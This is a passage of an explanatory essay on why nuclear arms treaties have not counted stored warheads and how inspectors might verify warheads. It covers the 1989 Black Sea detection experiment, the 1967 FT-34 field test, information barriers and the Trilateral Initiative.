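Scientists tested some of these ideas on a real warhead in 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet government wanted to limit the missiles and said a limit was verifiable. The American government said the missiles were too small and inconspicuous for that, and the US Navy did not want Soviet officials aboard its ships or anyone learning which ones carried nuclear weapons.

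Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged a demonstration with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. One Soviet academician had claimed that a detector could work from kilometres away, and another, Roald Sagdeev, wanted to prove him wrong. Cochran (2011), in a later talk also titled *The Black Sea Experiment*, says he heard that Gorbachev had overruled the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory to make a warhead available.

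On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile aboard. American and Soviet teams tried seven detectors. The Americans put a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray very precisely, directly on the launch tube, 73 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. A KGB officer watched the team to enforce a ten-minute limit, but the team got about 24 minutes of data by starting with periods they called calibration.

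The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second on the tube holding the warhead, against 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The energies matched uranium-235 and plutonium-239. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) estimated that the same equipment could have identified both materials from about four metres. A rise in the total count might have revealed the warhead from as far as 13 to 20 metres if the background radiation had been uniform. But the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres of ship, which cut that distance to two to five metres.

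The longest-range detection came from a Soviet helicopter carrying 2.5 square metres of neutron counters. In the Soviet half of *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) divided the ship into ten zones and set an alarm threshold for each. On a pass about 30 metres away, the counters recorded 6.9 counts a second above background from the zone with the warhead, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres, they recorded 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7.

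The 76-metre detection, often cited as the method's range, probably involved some luck. Scaling the closer reading by the inverse-square law predicts only about one count a second at that distance, well below the threshold. On the closer pass, the zone at the bow also just reached its threshold, although it held no warhead.

Two other Soviet detectors failed to detect the warhead. One was on a truck aboard a ship that passed alongside the cruiser. The American team concluded that this detector had picked up radioactivity in the cruiser's steel but could not distinguish the warhead. The other, a gamma-ray telescope on shore, was too far from the anchored cruiser.

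All of this happened under very favourable conditions. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) point out in the American half of *The Black Sea Experiment* that the launcher was above the deck and had no shielding. The Soviet hosts had also shown the Americans where to put their detector. Belyaev and colleagues say they did not consider concealment, and nobody tested a buried warhead. When the two teams met afterwards, they agreed that shielded warheads, warheads near a reactor and warheads without certain isotopes would be extremely hard or impossible to detect.

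The experiment was also easier than counting a stockpile because there was only one warhead to find. Belyaev and colleagues explain that their system could separate two sources only if they were at least about as far from each other as from the helicopter. If warheads in a bunker are two metres apart, a detector has to get within about two metres of them, which in practice means going inside. From further away, they register as a single source, whose strength depends on the shielding and the amount of plutonium in each warhead as well as the number of warheads. The Soviet Navy had used the system to spy on American ships since 1978. At the institute that built it, Cochran later heard that crews could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. They could detect bombs below the deck of an aircraft carrier but could not count them.

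The method would still fail if the bunker held more warheads. Fifty of them behind a metre of concrete would, in theory, shorten the 600-year wait to about three months. But their combined signal at 50 metres would be only about 0.1 percent of the background, which the Soviet team found varies by about 10 percent.

In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships. Bush said the American ones would go to "central storage areas", and neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. The withdrawals improved safety at sea, but they moved warheads from decks, where a passing helicopter could sometimes detect them, to depots, where it could not.

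### Watching the doors

Since Russia now opposes regular on-site inspections, some researchers have asked how much a treaty could do without them. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, propose "cooperative technical means". Older treaties only required a state not to interfere with the other side's satellites, but under this proposal it would help them. It would open silo doors when a satellite passed over, paint identifying codes on bombers and uncover the front section of a missile so that the satellite could count the reentry vehicles.

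For storage sites, the plan begins with inspectors visiting places that the host has declared empty of warheads. Satellites would then watch those places for new construction. At depots that do hold warheads, the host would promise not to move large vehicles or equipment without declaring it, and satellites would look for undeclared traffic.

The satellites could detect a truck's visit later from the tracks it left. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the returning echoes, including their *phase*, the point in the wave's cycle at which each one arrives. The phase is very sensitive to the distance between the satellite and the ground. When the satellite next passes over, a computer compares the new echoes with the old ones. They match closely except where the surface has been disturbed, so ground churned up by wheels appears as dark lines. The method works through clouds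 and in darkness. Analysts used it to find military vehicle tracks near Yelnya, in Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine.

The host could make tracks easier to see by covering the depot's roads with compacted sand or laying heavy metal chains across them. It could also put concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors, so that removing a warhead would take heavy machinery and more time. Morić and Korda suggest adding cameras and simple motion sensors on doors and gates.

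This is a sensible way to get warning of a large breakout. Knox estimates that trucks could bring another 480 weapons to American bomber bases within weeks. That would take a lot of traffic, and hiding all of it from regular radar passes over sanded roads would be hard. The warning would be much shorter for the roughly 300 weapons already at those bases, which would need only a short trip from bunker to aircraft.

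The proposed arrangement would not produce a count, and Morić and Korda don't claim that it would. What the host does with warheads inside a depot "would need not be regulated", they write, as long as the warheads stay away from their launchers. Satellite observations would be equally consistent with Russia having 1,000 or 2,000 nonstrategic warheads on the day the arrangement began. Morić and Korda also concede that current satellites cannot watch continuously and would probably miss transfers of only a few weapons.

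The proposal understates the problem of declared traffic. Warheads leave their bunkers regularly for maintenance, so a working depot would declare many trips a year, and radar cannot show whether a declared truck is carrying one warhead or four. Russia also moves tactical warheads by helicopter, according to LRT, and a helicopter leaves no tracks on a sanded road. Door sensors would help detect those movements. But they would let the inspector monitor the host's depot from inside, and both sides would have to trust the equipment, which is much of what made inspections difficult to negotiate.

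The host might also never declare a depot. Morić and Korda answer that a hidden stockpile large enough to matter would need fences, guards and bunkers that satellites could recognise. That is fairly convincing for hundreds of warheads, since few governments would risk leaving so many poorly guarded, but less convincing for a few dozen. The analysts studying Asipovichy knew where to look from a leaked intelligence report, and even then the early fences could have been for air-defence missiles.

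Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already expected satellites to be less useful once treaties moved from launchers to individual warheads. In *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring*, Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand (2013) proposed fixing to every warhead an electronic seal that would transmit its location and whether anyone had opened it. The seals would give a running count of the sealed warheads, but only after the host country had let inspectors into the bunkers to check each warhead and watch its seal being attached.

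## Reasons other than verification for leaving stored warheads out

Those seals would work only if the host let inspectors into its bunkers, and no treaty has ever made a government do that. The usual explanation for the gap is that nobody agreed to limit stored warheads because nobody could check such a limit. That explanation fits 1972 fairly well, when satellites did nearly all the checking, but it fits 2002 badly. The Moscow Treaty of that year limited the two governments' strategic warheads with no new means of checking the number, yet it let each keep as many as it liked in storage. If they could do without verification for the warheads on their missiles, something else must have helped to keep the stored ones out.

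### Too slow for a surprise attack

Negotiators may have left stored warheads out because neither side feared them enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* (2014) says Cold War negotiators concentrated on the weapons that each side found most threatening. For the United States, those were the Soviet Union's heavy land-based missiles, which analysts feared could destroy American missiles in their silos before launch.

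The Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles with up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads. Aiming two at each of the 1,054 American silos of the SALT I period would have taken 2,108, leaving almost a thousand for other targets. START I cut the heavy missiles by half, to 154, which could carry 1,540 warheads, too few to aim two at every silo. This calculation left out stored warheads because an attacker would first have had to mount them on missiles, and the other side might have noticed.

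The first-strike explanation can account for the early treaties, when each side had thousands of warheads ready to fire, but it has become much weaker as both sides have cut their deployed warheads. The United States now has more warheads in reserve than on its missiles. By Knox's figures, it could add about 1,430 weapons in six months to a force of roughly 1,700. That is too slow for a surprise attack but fast enough to matter in a long crisis or an arms race.

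### A reserve each side wanted to manage alone

Because the treaties set no limit on spare warheads, each government decided for itself how many it needed and when to put them back on missiles. Several American presidents cut the stored stockpile unilaterally. The Congressional Research Service describes such cuts as part of normal Pentagon planning, made without Congress's explicit approval. A treaty limit would have required Russian consent and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and reversing it would have been even harder.

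In the 2002 negotiations, Russian officials wanted the cuts to be irreversible and objected to a treaty that let the United States take warheads off missiles and keep them. The Bush administration refused to promise to destroy them. In its nuclear posture review, it had already planned for a "responsive force" of warheads that crews could return to service over weeks, months or years. Russia eventually signed the treaty anyway. Verification had little to do with this dispute, since the administration did not want a limit on stored warheads.

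American officials still describe the reserve as an asset. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" and could use it to expand its forces if the president ordered it (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*).

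### Two arsenals that do not match

In the same speech, DiNanno called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticized New START for leaving them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. He was asking for a limit on the stored warheads that Russia values most while advertising the ones that the United States values most.

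Almost all of the American reserve is strategic, while most of Russia's is nonstrategic, and Russian planners have long regarded those nonstrategic weapons as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces. The same limit can therefore affect the two countries very differently, depending on which weapons it covers. The ceilings below are hypothetical, and the cuts are calculated from the 2026 estimates of Kristensen and colleagues, assuming an American nonstrategic arsenal of about 200 bombs.

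| Equal ceiling for each side | American cut | Russian cut |
|---|---|---|
| 800 strategic warheads in reserve | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| 200 nonstrategic warheads | None | About 1,600 |
| 3,500 warheads of all kinds, excluding retired ones | About 200 | About 900 |

Russia would welcome the limit in the first row and the United States the one in the second. Even a perfect warhead detector would not change any number in the table. As a compromise, a single ceiling on all warheads would let each side decide which ones to give up, but it would still require a larger cut from Russia and leave out the other things Russia wants to discuss, above all American missile defences.

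### Inspections run both ways

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, gives a reason more closely related to verification. In her foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), she points out that both sides have to accept the same inspections. Russian inspectors may do anything at a US Air Force or Navy site that American inspectors do at a Russian depot. If inspections slow operations too much, or reveal too much about how a warhead works, the American government will reject them too.

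The disruption from inspecting stored warheads is easy to underestimate. A halt to movements at a warhead depot, like the one New START imposed at missile bases, would delay the trucks that take warheads for maintenance. At a submarine base, it could also delay the loading of a submarine due to go on patrol. Inspectors would learn where warheads were, at least for that day, information that both militaries normally guard closely.

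Some access was possible, however, when both sides wanted it. From 1995 to 2013, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency helped the Russian defence ministry protect and account for the warheads in its storage sites. Pomper and colleagues drew on that experience, which taught Americans a good deal about how Russian depots normally operate. The work was meant to prevent theft and never gave the United States a count, but it weakens the idea that Russian depots were simply closed to foreigners. Russia could allow some access in return for security equipment and American money, but it had far less reason to do so for a limit it did not want.

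### The transparency talks of the 1990s

The two governments have discussed warheads directly on several occasions, and the reasons the talks failed are better evidence than general statements about motives.

In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to make their nuclear cuts more transparent and harder to reverse. That March their energy ministers proposed mutual inspections of plutonium from dismantled warheads, and specialists from each country visited a plutonium site in the other. In September the presidents agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and of *fissile materials*, the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible. A joint statement in May 1995 repeated the plan and called for regular exchanges.

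The governments planned to exchange figures first and then work out ways to check them, including by monitoring stores of material from dismantled weapons. Before exchanging secret figures, they needed a legal agreement to protect each other's classified information. Negotiators were still working on that agreement in late 1995 when Russia broke off the talks, saying it needed to review its policy, and the talks never resumed.

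Russia did not fully explain the decision, but it had several reasons to let the subject drop. Its security services were reluctant to disclose warhead numbers, and relations were worsening over Bosnia and the plan to expand NATO. Neither reason concerned the technical difficulty of detecting stored warheads. The talks ended before either government had given the other any figures to check.

A government can also publish the size of its stockpile on its own. The United States did so in 2010, when it announced that it had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Russia has not done the same. An unchecked declaration is weak evidence, but inspectors can test it later. Since a government can make one without any inspections, refusing to do so is a choice about secrecy.

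### Helsinki and START III

Clinton and Yeltsin tried again at Helsinki on 21 March 1997, with a framework for a START III treaty. It would have cut each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. For the first time, the two presidents also proposed that a strategic treaty deal with the warheads themselves. Their joint statement called for measures on the "transparency of strategic nuclear warhead inventories" and on the destruction of warheads, to prevent a rapid increase in their number. Experts were to look at tactical weapons and sea-launched cruise missiles as separate issues.

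The language about rapid increases addressed a Russian worry. START II, signed in 1993, banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia relied on those missiles and would have to scrap many of them, while the United States could keep its Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and store the rest. Destroying the spare warheads would have reduced the American advantage. The United States wanted to know more about Russia's warheads and how securely Russia kept them.

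The presidents left the method of checking to their negotiators. In a 1997 report, the Department of Energy considered how inspectors might use seals and radiation measurements to follow warheads from a depot to Pantex and through dismantlement. Negotiators never wrote such a system into a treaty, because the Helsinki statement called for talks to begin only after START II entered into force, which it never did.

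START II never entered into force. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament waited until April 2000, and then made its approval conditional on the United States accepting a set of agreements about missile defence, which the Senate never approved. In preliminary discussions on START III, Russia pressed for a limit of about 1,500 warheads, lower than the Pentagon would accept, and the United States wanted to change the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

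The START III talks stopped over missile defence and the size of the cuts, before verification could block the treaty. The Bush administration then chose a treaty that did not cover stored warheads. Verification might have blocked START III later, because following warheads through an American or Russian weapons plant would have raised every problem of secrecy that Gottemoeller describes.

### The Senate's condition on New START

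When the Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, it attached a condition about the tactical weapons the treaty left out. Before the treaty took effect, the president had to certify that the United States would seek negotiations with Russia within a year on the disparity in tactical weapons, and would aim to "secure and reduce" them in a verifiable manner. Pomper and colleagues trace the long-standing American goal of direct limits on warheads partly to the Senate's resolution.

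The condition did not describe how anyone would verify the result. Another part of the same provision hurt the chances of success more, because it required the president to certify that the negotiations would not include missile defence, the subject Russia most wanted to raise. Russia also wanted the United States to withdraw its nuclear bombs from Europe before any talks on tactical weapons, and NATO governments were unwilling to accept that precondition.

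Barack Obama gave the certification, and New START entered into force in February 2011. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service found that formal negotiations still had not begun, partly because of disagreements over tactical weapons and missile defence. The condition did make warhead limits an official American aim, which both the Trump and Biden administrations later pursued. But the senators presumably knew that Russia would be reluctant to negotiate, and a more cynical reading, which may be too harsh, is that the condition helped some of them to vote for a treaty that omitted tactical weapons.

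### The one-year freeze of October 2020

The United States and Russia came closest to limiting all their warheads in a brief exchange before the American election of 2020. New START was due to expire the following February, and the Trump administration would extend it only if Russia also froze its total number of warheads, including tactical ones. On 16 October Vladimir Putin proposed extending the treaty for at least a year without conditions, and the White House refused.

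Four days later, the Russian foreign ministry offered a one-year extension and a political commitment to freeze the number of warheads on both sides for a year, provided the United States added no further demands. The State Department welcomed the offer and said it was ready to meet immediately to complete a "verifiable" agreement.

American officials wanted to define a warhead, agree on the number to freeze and decide how to check it. They had talked about stationing monitors outside production plants, an arrangement that Russia had been glad to end at Votkinsk. Russian officials saw all this as the kind of extra demand they had just ruled out. The talks made no progress before the election, and in February 2021 the new Biden administration and Russia extended New START for the full five years, with no freeze.

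Here the disagreement was in fact about verification. Without a declared starting number, it would have been almost impossible for either side to prove that the other had broken the freeze. The American demand was therefore reasonable, but the timetable was unrealistic. New START's inspection rules took about a year to negotiate, and they dealt mostly with missiles, silos and bombers that inspectors already knew how to count. Negotiators could not have devised a system for counting stored warheads in the two weeks before an election, or soon enough to be of much use to a twelve-month freeze.

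Both sides also had other reasons to hold out. Donald Trump wanted an agreement to show voters, while Putin could expect Joe Biden, who was leading in the polls and supported New START, to extend it without a freeze. If both sides had badly wanted the freeze, Russia could have offered to disclose its total number of warheads as a first step, and the United States could have accepted the unverified pledge for a year while it negotiated inspections. The United States had already accepted an unverified limit in 2002.

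### From the end of New START to Shenzhen

Five years later New START ran out for good. Russia had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year. In an interview published in January 2026, Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," adding that he would get a better agreement and probably bring in other countries (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On 4 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called real arms control "impossible" without China (quoted in Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

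*Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) recounts that the treaty's last day opened with a report that the United States and Russia would act in good faith for six months while they discussed changes. Later that day, Trump announced that he would replace the treaty instead of extending it. The next morning, DiNanno told the Geneva conference that a new agreement would have to account for all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. *What comes after New START?*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, supports limiting all Russian warheads "and presumably all U.S." ones. The "presumably" is fair because DiNanno had just described the American reserve as something the president might use.

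Russian officials have sounded more eager for talks in some months than in others. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy toward Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). In September, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

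On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, in the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. China and Russia said the three had agreed on a declaration repeating that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to a Reuters report by Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua and the Kremlin released the text, and Trump flew home without commenting on the meeting, according to a longer version of the report published by AsiaOne (2026) under the same title. The declaration also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

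Trump had told Fox News that morning that China might stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing" to do. On paper, the United States could give up almost that many from its reserve without taking any warheads off missiles. The remark was offhand, not a negotiating position, but it fits the long American reluctance to part with stored warheads.

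The next day Ryabkov said that the meeting might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. In its December commentary, the Arms Control Association proposes that the five established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. That promise would leave warheads in bunkers uncounted, but for missiles, inspectors could check it much as they did under New START.

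### How much verification explains

Of the four episodes, only the 2020 freeze broke down over verification, and even then both governments had political reasons to let it fail. Russia ended the transparency talks before there was anything to verify. START III collapsed along with an earlier treaty, amid a dispute over missile defence, and the talks the Senate asked for in 2010 never started. In 2026 American officials have mostly blamed the lack of a treaty on China and on Russia's tactical weapons, while Ryabkov has blamed American policy toward Russia.

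This probably understates the influence of verification. Officials seldom build a treaty around a number they know they cannot check, and a proposal that is never made leaves no failed negotiation for historians to study. This reluctance explains a good deal of the SALT agreements. The difficulty of verification also strengthens the other motives, because the United States and Russia each see their own reserve as more valuable insurance when they cannot tell how many warheads the other has hidden.

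The difficulty of verification only partly explains why treaties left stored warheads uncounted. Since the mid-1990s it has been one of several obstacles, and negotiators often ran into others first. It has also given governments that want to keep their reserves a convenient excuse, because they can call a limit unverifiable, then refuse the inspections that would make it verifiable, and appear cautious in both cases.

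Better verification would therefore not have produced a treaty by itself. It could, however, remove the excuse that a limit on stored warheads can't be verified, and give governments that did want a limit some way to check it. They would have to start by working out how a Russian inspector could confirm that an object in an American bunker is a warhead without learning how to build one, a problem the 1990s talks barely reached.

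## Recognising a warhead without learning its design

The US government had tried to measure the difficulty thirty years before those talks. In September 1965 it proposed that the two countries each destroy a substantial number of nuclear weapons under inspection and transfer the uranium-235 to peaceful uses, 60,000 kilograms from the United States and 40,000 from the Soviet Union. Soviet inspectors would have watched at American facilities, so the government first rehearsed the inspection with Americans in their place. The rehearsal, Field Test FT-34, ran from June to October 1967 at Pantex and three other weapons plants. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the results.

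### Forty weapons and 32 fakes

The agency mixed 40 real bombs and warheads, all due for retirement, with 32 fakes. Twenty-six inspectors, nearly all serving officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, examined the items in small teams and called each one real or fake. They had to call an item real unless they could give a reason to doubt it. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, noted every secret the inspectors had a chance to see.

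The test had four levels of access, each of which added something to the one before.

| What inspectors could do | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the outside, measure and weigh | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
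| Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

Overall, 49 percent of the calls were correct at the lowest level and 81 percent at the highest. The 49 percent is lower than the 56 percent someone would have scored by calling every weapon real, since 40 of the 72 weapons were real.

The planners designed four types of fake, three of which inspectors were supposed to be able to detect. Inspectors were expected to catch a practice bomb with a small ball of plutonium inside as soon as they could look through its access door. They needed a gamma-ray detector to catch a fake artillery shell and X-rays to catch an altered Mk 28 bomb. The planners expected the last type, a modified training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to fool everyone. They therefore expected inspectors to catch at most 75 percent of the fakes, and the inspectors caught somewhat fewer.

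The classified items in the table come from the whole exercise, including plant tours and the disposal of parts, and some secrets appear more than once. If each secret is counted once, inspectors could have learned 33 at the lowest level and 60 at the highest. The X-ray plates account for the whole increase from 60 classified items to 112.

Other leaks were harder to foresee. Empty shipping containers revealed the dimensions of plutonium cores, and the length of an antenna on the outside of one weapon revealed the frequency of its radar. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a room that workers had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed another secret. The agency thought a purpose-built plant, with standard tools and with tape over the revealing parts of each weapon, would expose only one classified item at the lowest level of access. At the highest level it would still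 expose 59, because nearly all of those were on the X-ray plates.

After the field test, specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same weapons on paper. When they had complete information about what was inside, they judged every weapon correctly, though some were only 99 percent sure that the real ones would explode with their full force. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff memo *Project Cloud Gap* (November 1967) did not recommend a test firing, but concluded that nobody could be certain a weapon was real "short of firing the devices".

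FT-34 quantified a dilemma that has complicated warhead inspection ever since. An X-ray plate helps to convince an inspector that a warhead is real by showing how it is built, so the host cannot easily prove the warhead is real without revealing its design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added a legal problem by forbidding nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The United States therefore may not show a warhead's design to an inspector from a country without such weapons.

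### In the host's laboratory

The inspectors also had to confirm that the metal from the dismantled weapons was as pure, and as rich in uranium-235, as the host said. They tested the metal in the plants' own laboratories, where the staff had orders to deceive them. Technicians swapped chemicals while the inspectors watched. The technicians also hid a second sample inside a mass spectrometer, a machine that sorts atoms by weight, and switched to it by remote control after the inspectors had loaded their own sample.

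The staff cheated on 187 of the 504 steps in the analysis, and the inspectors caught them seven times, mostly by luck. Once, a technician remarked in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed a part of the spectrometer the night before. A final team of three professional scientists from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant faced twelve deceptions and caught none.

Specialists who reviewed the test thought a host could make uranium appear to contain about 5 percent more uranium-235 than it did. In a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, the host could then withhold nearly 3,000 kilograms, enough for more than 200 warheads at 12 kilograms each. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in laboratories they fully controlled.

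That works well for lumps of metal that the host has melted and blended to remove their secrets, but not for an intact warhead, because no host will let inspectors carry detailed measurements of one back to their own laboratory.

### When it matters that the warhead is real

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff had doubted from the start that FT-34 was worth doing. They thought it did not matter whether the destroyed weapons were real, as long as each side handed over the promised uranium and plutonium. Checking only the material makes sense if the aim is to shrink the supply for future weapons. It does much less to limit existing warheads, because a state with spare uranium could hand that over and keep its warheads.

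A ceiling on all warheads could also postpone the need to measure real warheads. In *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Göttsche and Glaser describe an arrangement in which inspectors accept as a warhead anything the host declares to be one. They would measure only the other objects, to confirm that these were not warheads, much as New START's inspectors did with neutron detectors. The equipment for this already exists.

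The weakness would appear when the limit was lowered. A state that had declared 2,000 warheads, 300 of them dummies, could meet a new limit of 1,700 by scrapping the dummies. Göttsche and Glaser think that inspectors who followed the declared objects through storage and maintenance for years might become confident enough that they were real. That may be true of warheads that are moved often, but it is less persuasive for warheads that sit in one bunker for a decade, and inspectors would eventually want to take measurements of those.

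### A machine that shows only the answer

Since the late 1980s, most research has tried to get around the dilemma with an *information barrier*, which is a combination of hardware and procedures that takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed result. The simplest kind tests for *attributes*, which are agreed properties that a warhead should have. An inspection would go roughly like this:

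1. The host puts the warhead, or its plutonium core, in a closed container and places it beside the detectors.
2. One detector measures the energy of each gamma ray, and another records when neutrons arrive. Both send their data to a computer in a sealed box.
3. The computer calculates the agreed properties, such as the mass of plutonium.
4. It compares each result with a threshold that the two sides have negotiated.
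5. The box shows a green light if the item passes and a red light if it fails, and then erases the data.

A core might contain 4 kilograms of weapon plutonium, of which 6 percent is plutonium-240. The computer would use the bursts of neutrons from splitting nuclei to estimate that the core contains about 240 grams of plutonium-240. It would use the gamma rays to estimate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the main ingredient, at about 0.064. Dividing 240 grams by 0.064 gives 3,750 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of about 4 kilograms. If the thresholds are a ratio below 0.1 and a mass above 2 kilograms, the light turns green. The inspector learns that the core has more than 2 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, but not how much more.

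Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, compare seven attribute systems that American, Russian, British, Norwegian and Chinese laboratories have built or designed. Together, the systems use six plutonium attributes.

| Attribute | Typical test | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Plutonium detected | An ordinary bomb or an empty case |
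| Isotope ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel |
| Mass | Above an agreed minimum, such as 2 kg | A small sample used as bait |
| Age | Separated before an agreed date | Recently produced material |
| Absence of oxide | Metal, not powder | Material from civilian stores |
| Symmetry | Radiation similar from different sides | Loose pieces in a box |

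One American design also tests for uranium and high explosive, which matters because some warheads may contain no plutonium at all.

The thresholds are hard to choose because they can also leak secrets. The United States has said that every American core containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. If a real core had 1.5 kilograms, a 2-kilogram test would wrongly reject it, and the red light would reveal that it contained less than 2 kilograms. Lowering the threshold to 500 grams would avoid this for American cores, but a cheat would then need only a quarter as much plutonium for each fake. Yan and Glaser find broad agreement that an inspection should test for plutonium or enriched uranium, but no agreement on how much to require.

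### The Trilateral Initiative

The largest official effort to build such a system began in September 1996. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, wanted to place surplus weapon plutonium under permanent inspection. Much of it was still in warhead parts whose shapes and masses were secret. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo recount in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that experts from the three sides considered every measurement the IAEA already used on such materials and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose an information barrier that tested for three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotope ratio and its mass.

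The experts also considered having the equipment confirm that an item was a warhead or had come from one, but decided that the risk to secrecy was too high. The IAEA would accept secret plutonium objects without trying to establish what they had been. A green light would therefore have shown only that a container held weapon-grade plutonium, which makes the Trilateral Initiative a weaker precedent for counting warheads than it first appears.

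In one of two demonstrations from this period, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that tested an item for all six plutonium attributes and displayed only yes or no for each. The item passed this test, held in August 2000. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) report knowing of only one case in which the United States cleared an information barrier for use on a secret object in front of Russian visitors. That case was probably the Los Alamos demonstration. The visitors could not check that the equipment's results were genuine.

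The other demonstration took place in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, with a device that Russian scientists had built with American help. The device tested for the three attributes of the Trilateral Initiative. The scientists ran it in both a secure mode and an open mode on several kilograms of reference plutonium. The open mode lets inspectors check that the device gives the right answer for plutonium of known mass, but it does not prove that the device will behave the same way when the numbers are hidden. A device could be built to behave differently in each mode, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software could detect when a test was under way.

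The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. The United States had planned to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement, and the new governments in both countries had other priorities. In their final summary, the experts said they had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems too generous, since Cliff and colleagues report that two large questions were still unsettled when the work stopped: how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, and what would happen after a red light.

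### Britain and Norway build one together

Scientists from nuclear-armed states did most of the work on the Trilateral Initiative's barrier. Norwegian specialists who later reviewed British research on such barriers warned that countries without nuclear weapons might not trust one, even if it worked. In 2007 Britain and Norway set out to design one together.

Engineers built two prototypes from one agreed design in 2009, one in each country, and completed a second jointly designed system in 2010, according to the UK government (2012). The device had a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered control unit made from cheap commercial parts. The teams used cobalt-60, a common radioactive material, in place of plutonium. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that this let them discuss every technical detail without risk of spreading weapons knowledge.

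The teams also rehearsed a full inspection, in which an invented country dismantled a mock bomb called Odin while inspectors from another invented country watched. The control unit was to show green if the cobalt was present and red if it was absent. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the project, describe the device as a test of whether the two countries could design and build something together. Their success was an achievement because nuclear-armed states had mostly kept the subject to themselves.

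But it was an easy test of warhead recognition, because cobalt-60 gives off two strong gamma rays that are hard to confuse with anything else, while measuring the isotope ratio of plutonium means separating many faint ones. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) examined a later version, which was meant to detect plutonium-239 and measure its ratio to plutonium-240. Neither version measured mass, so in principle a small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could pass.

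### Matching a fingerprint

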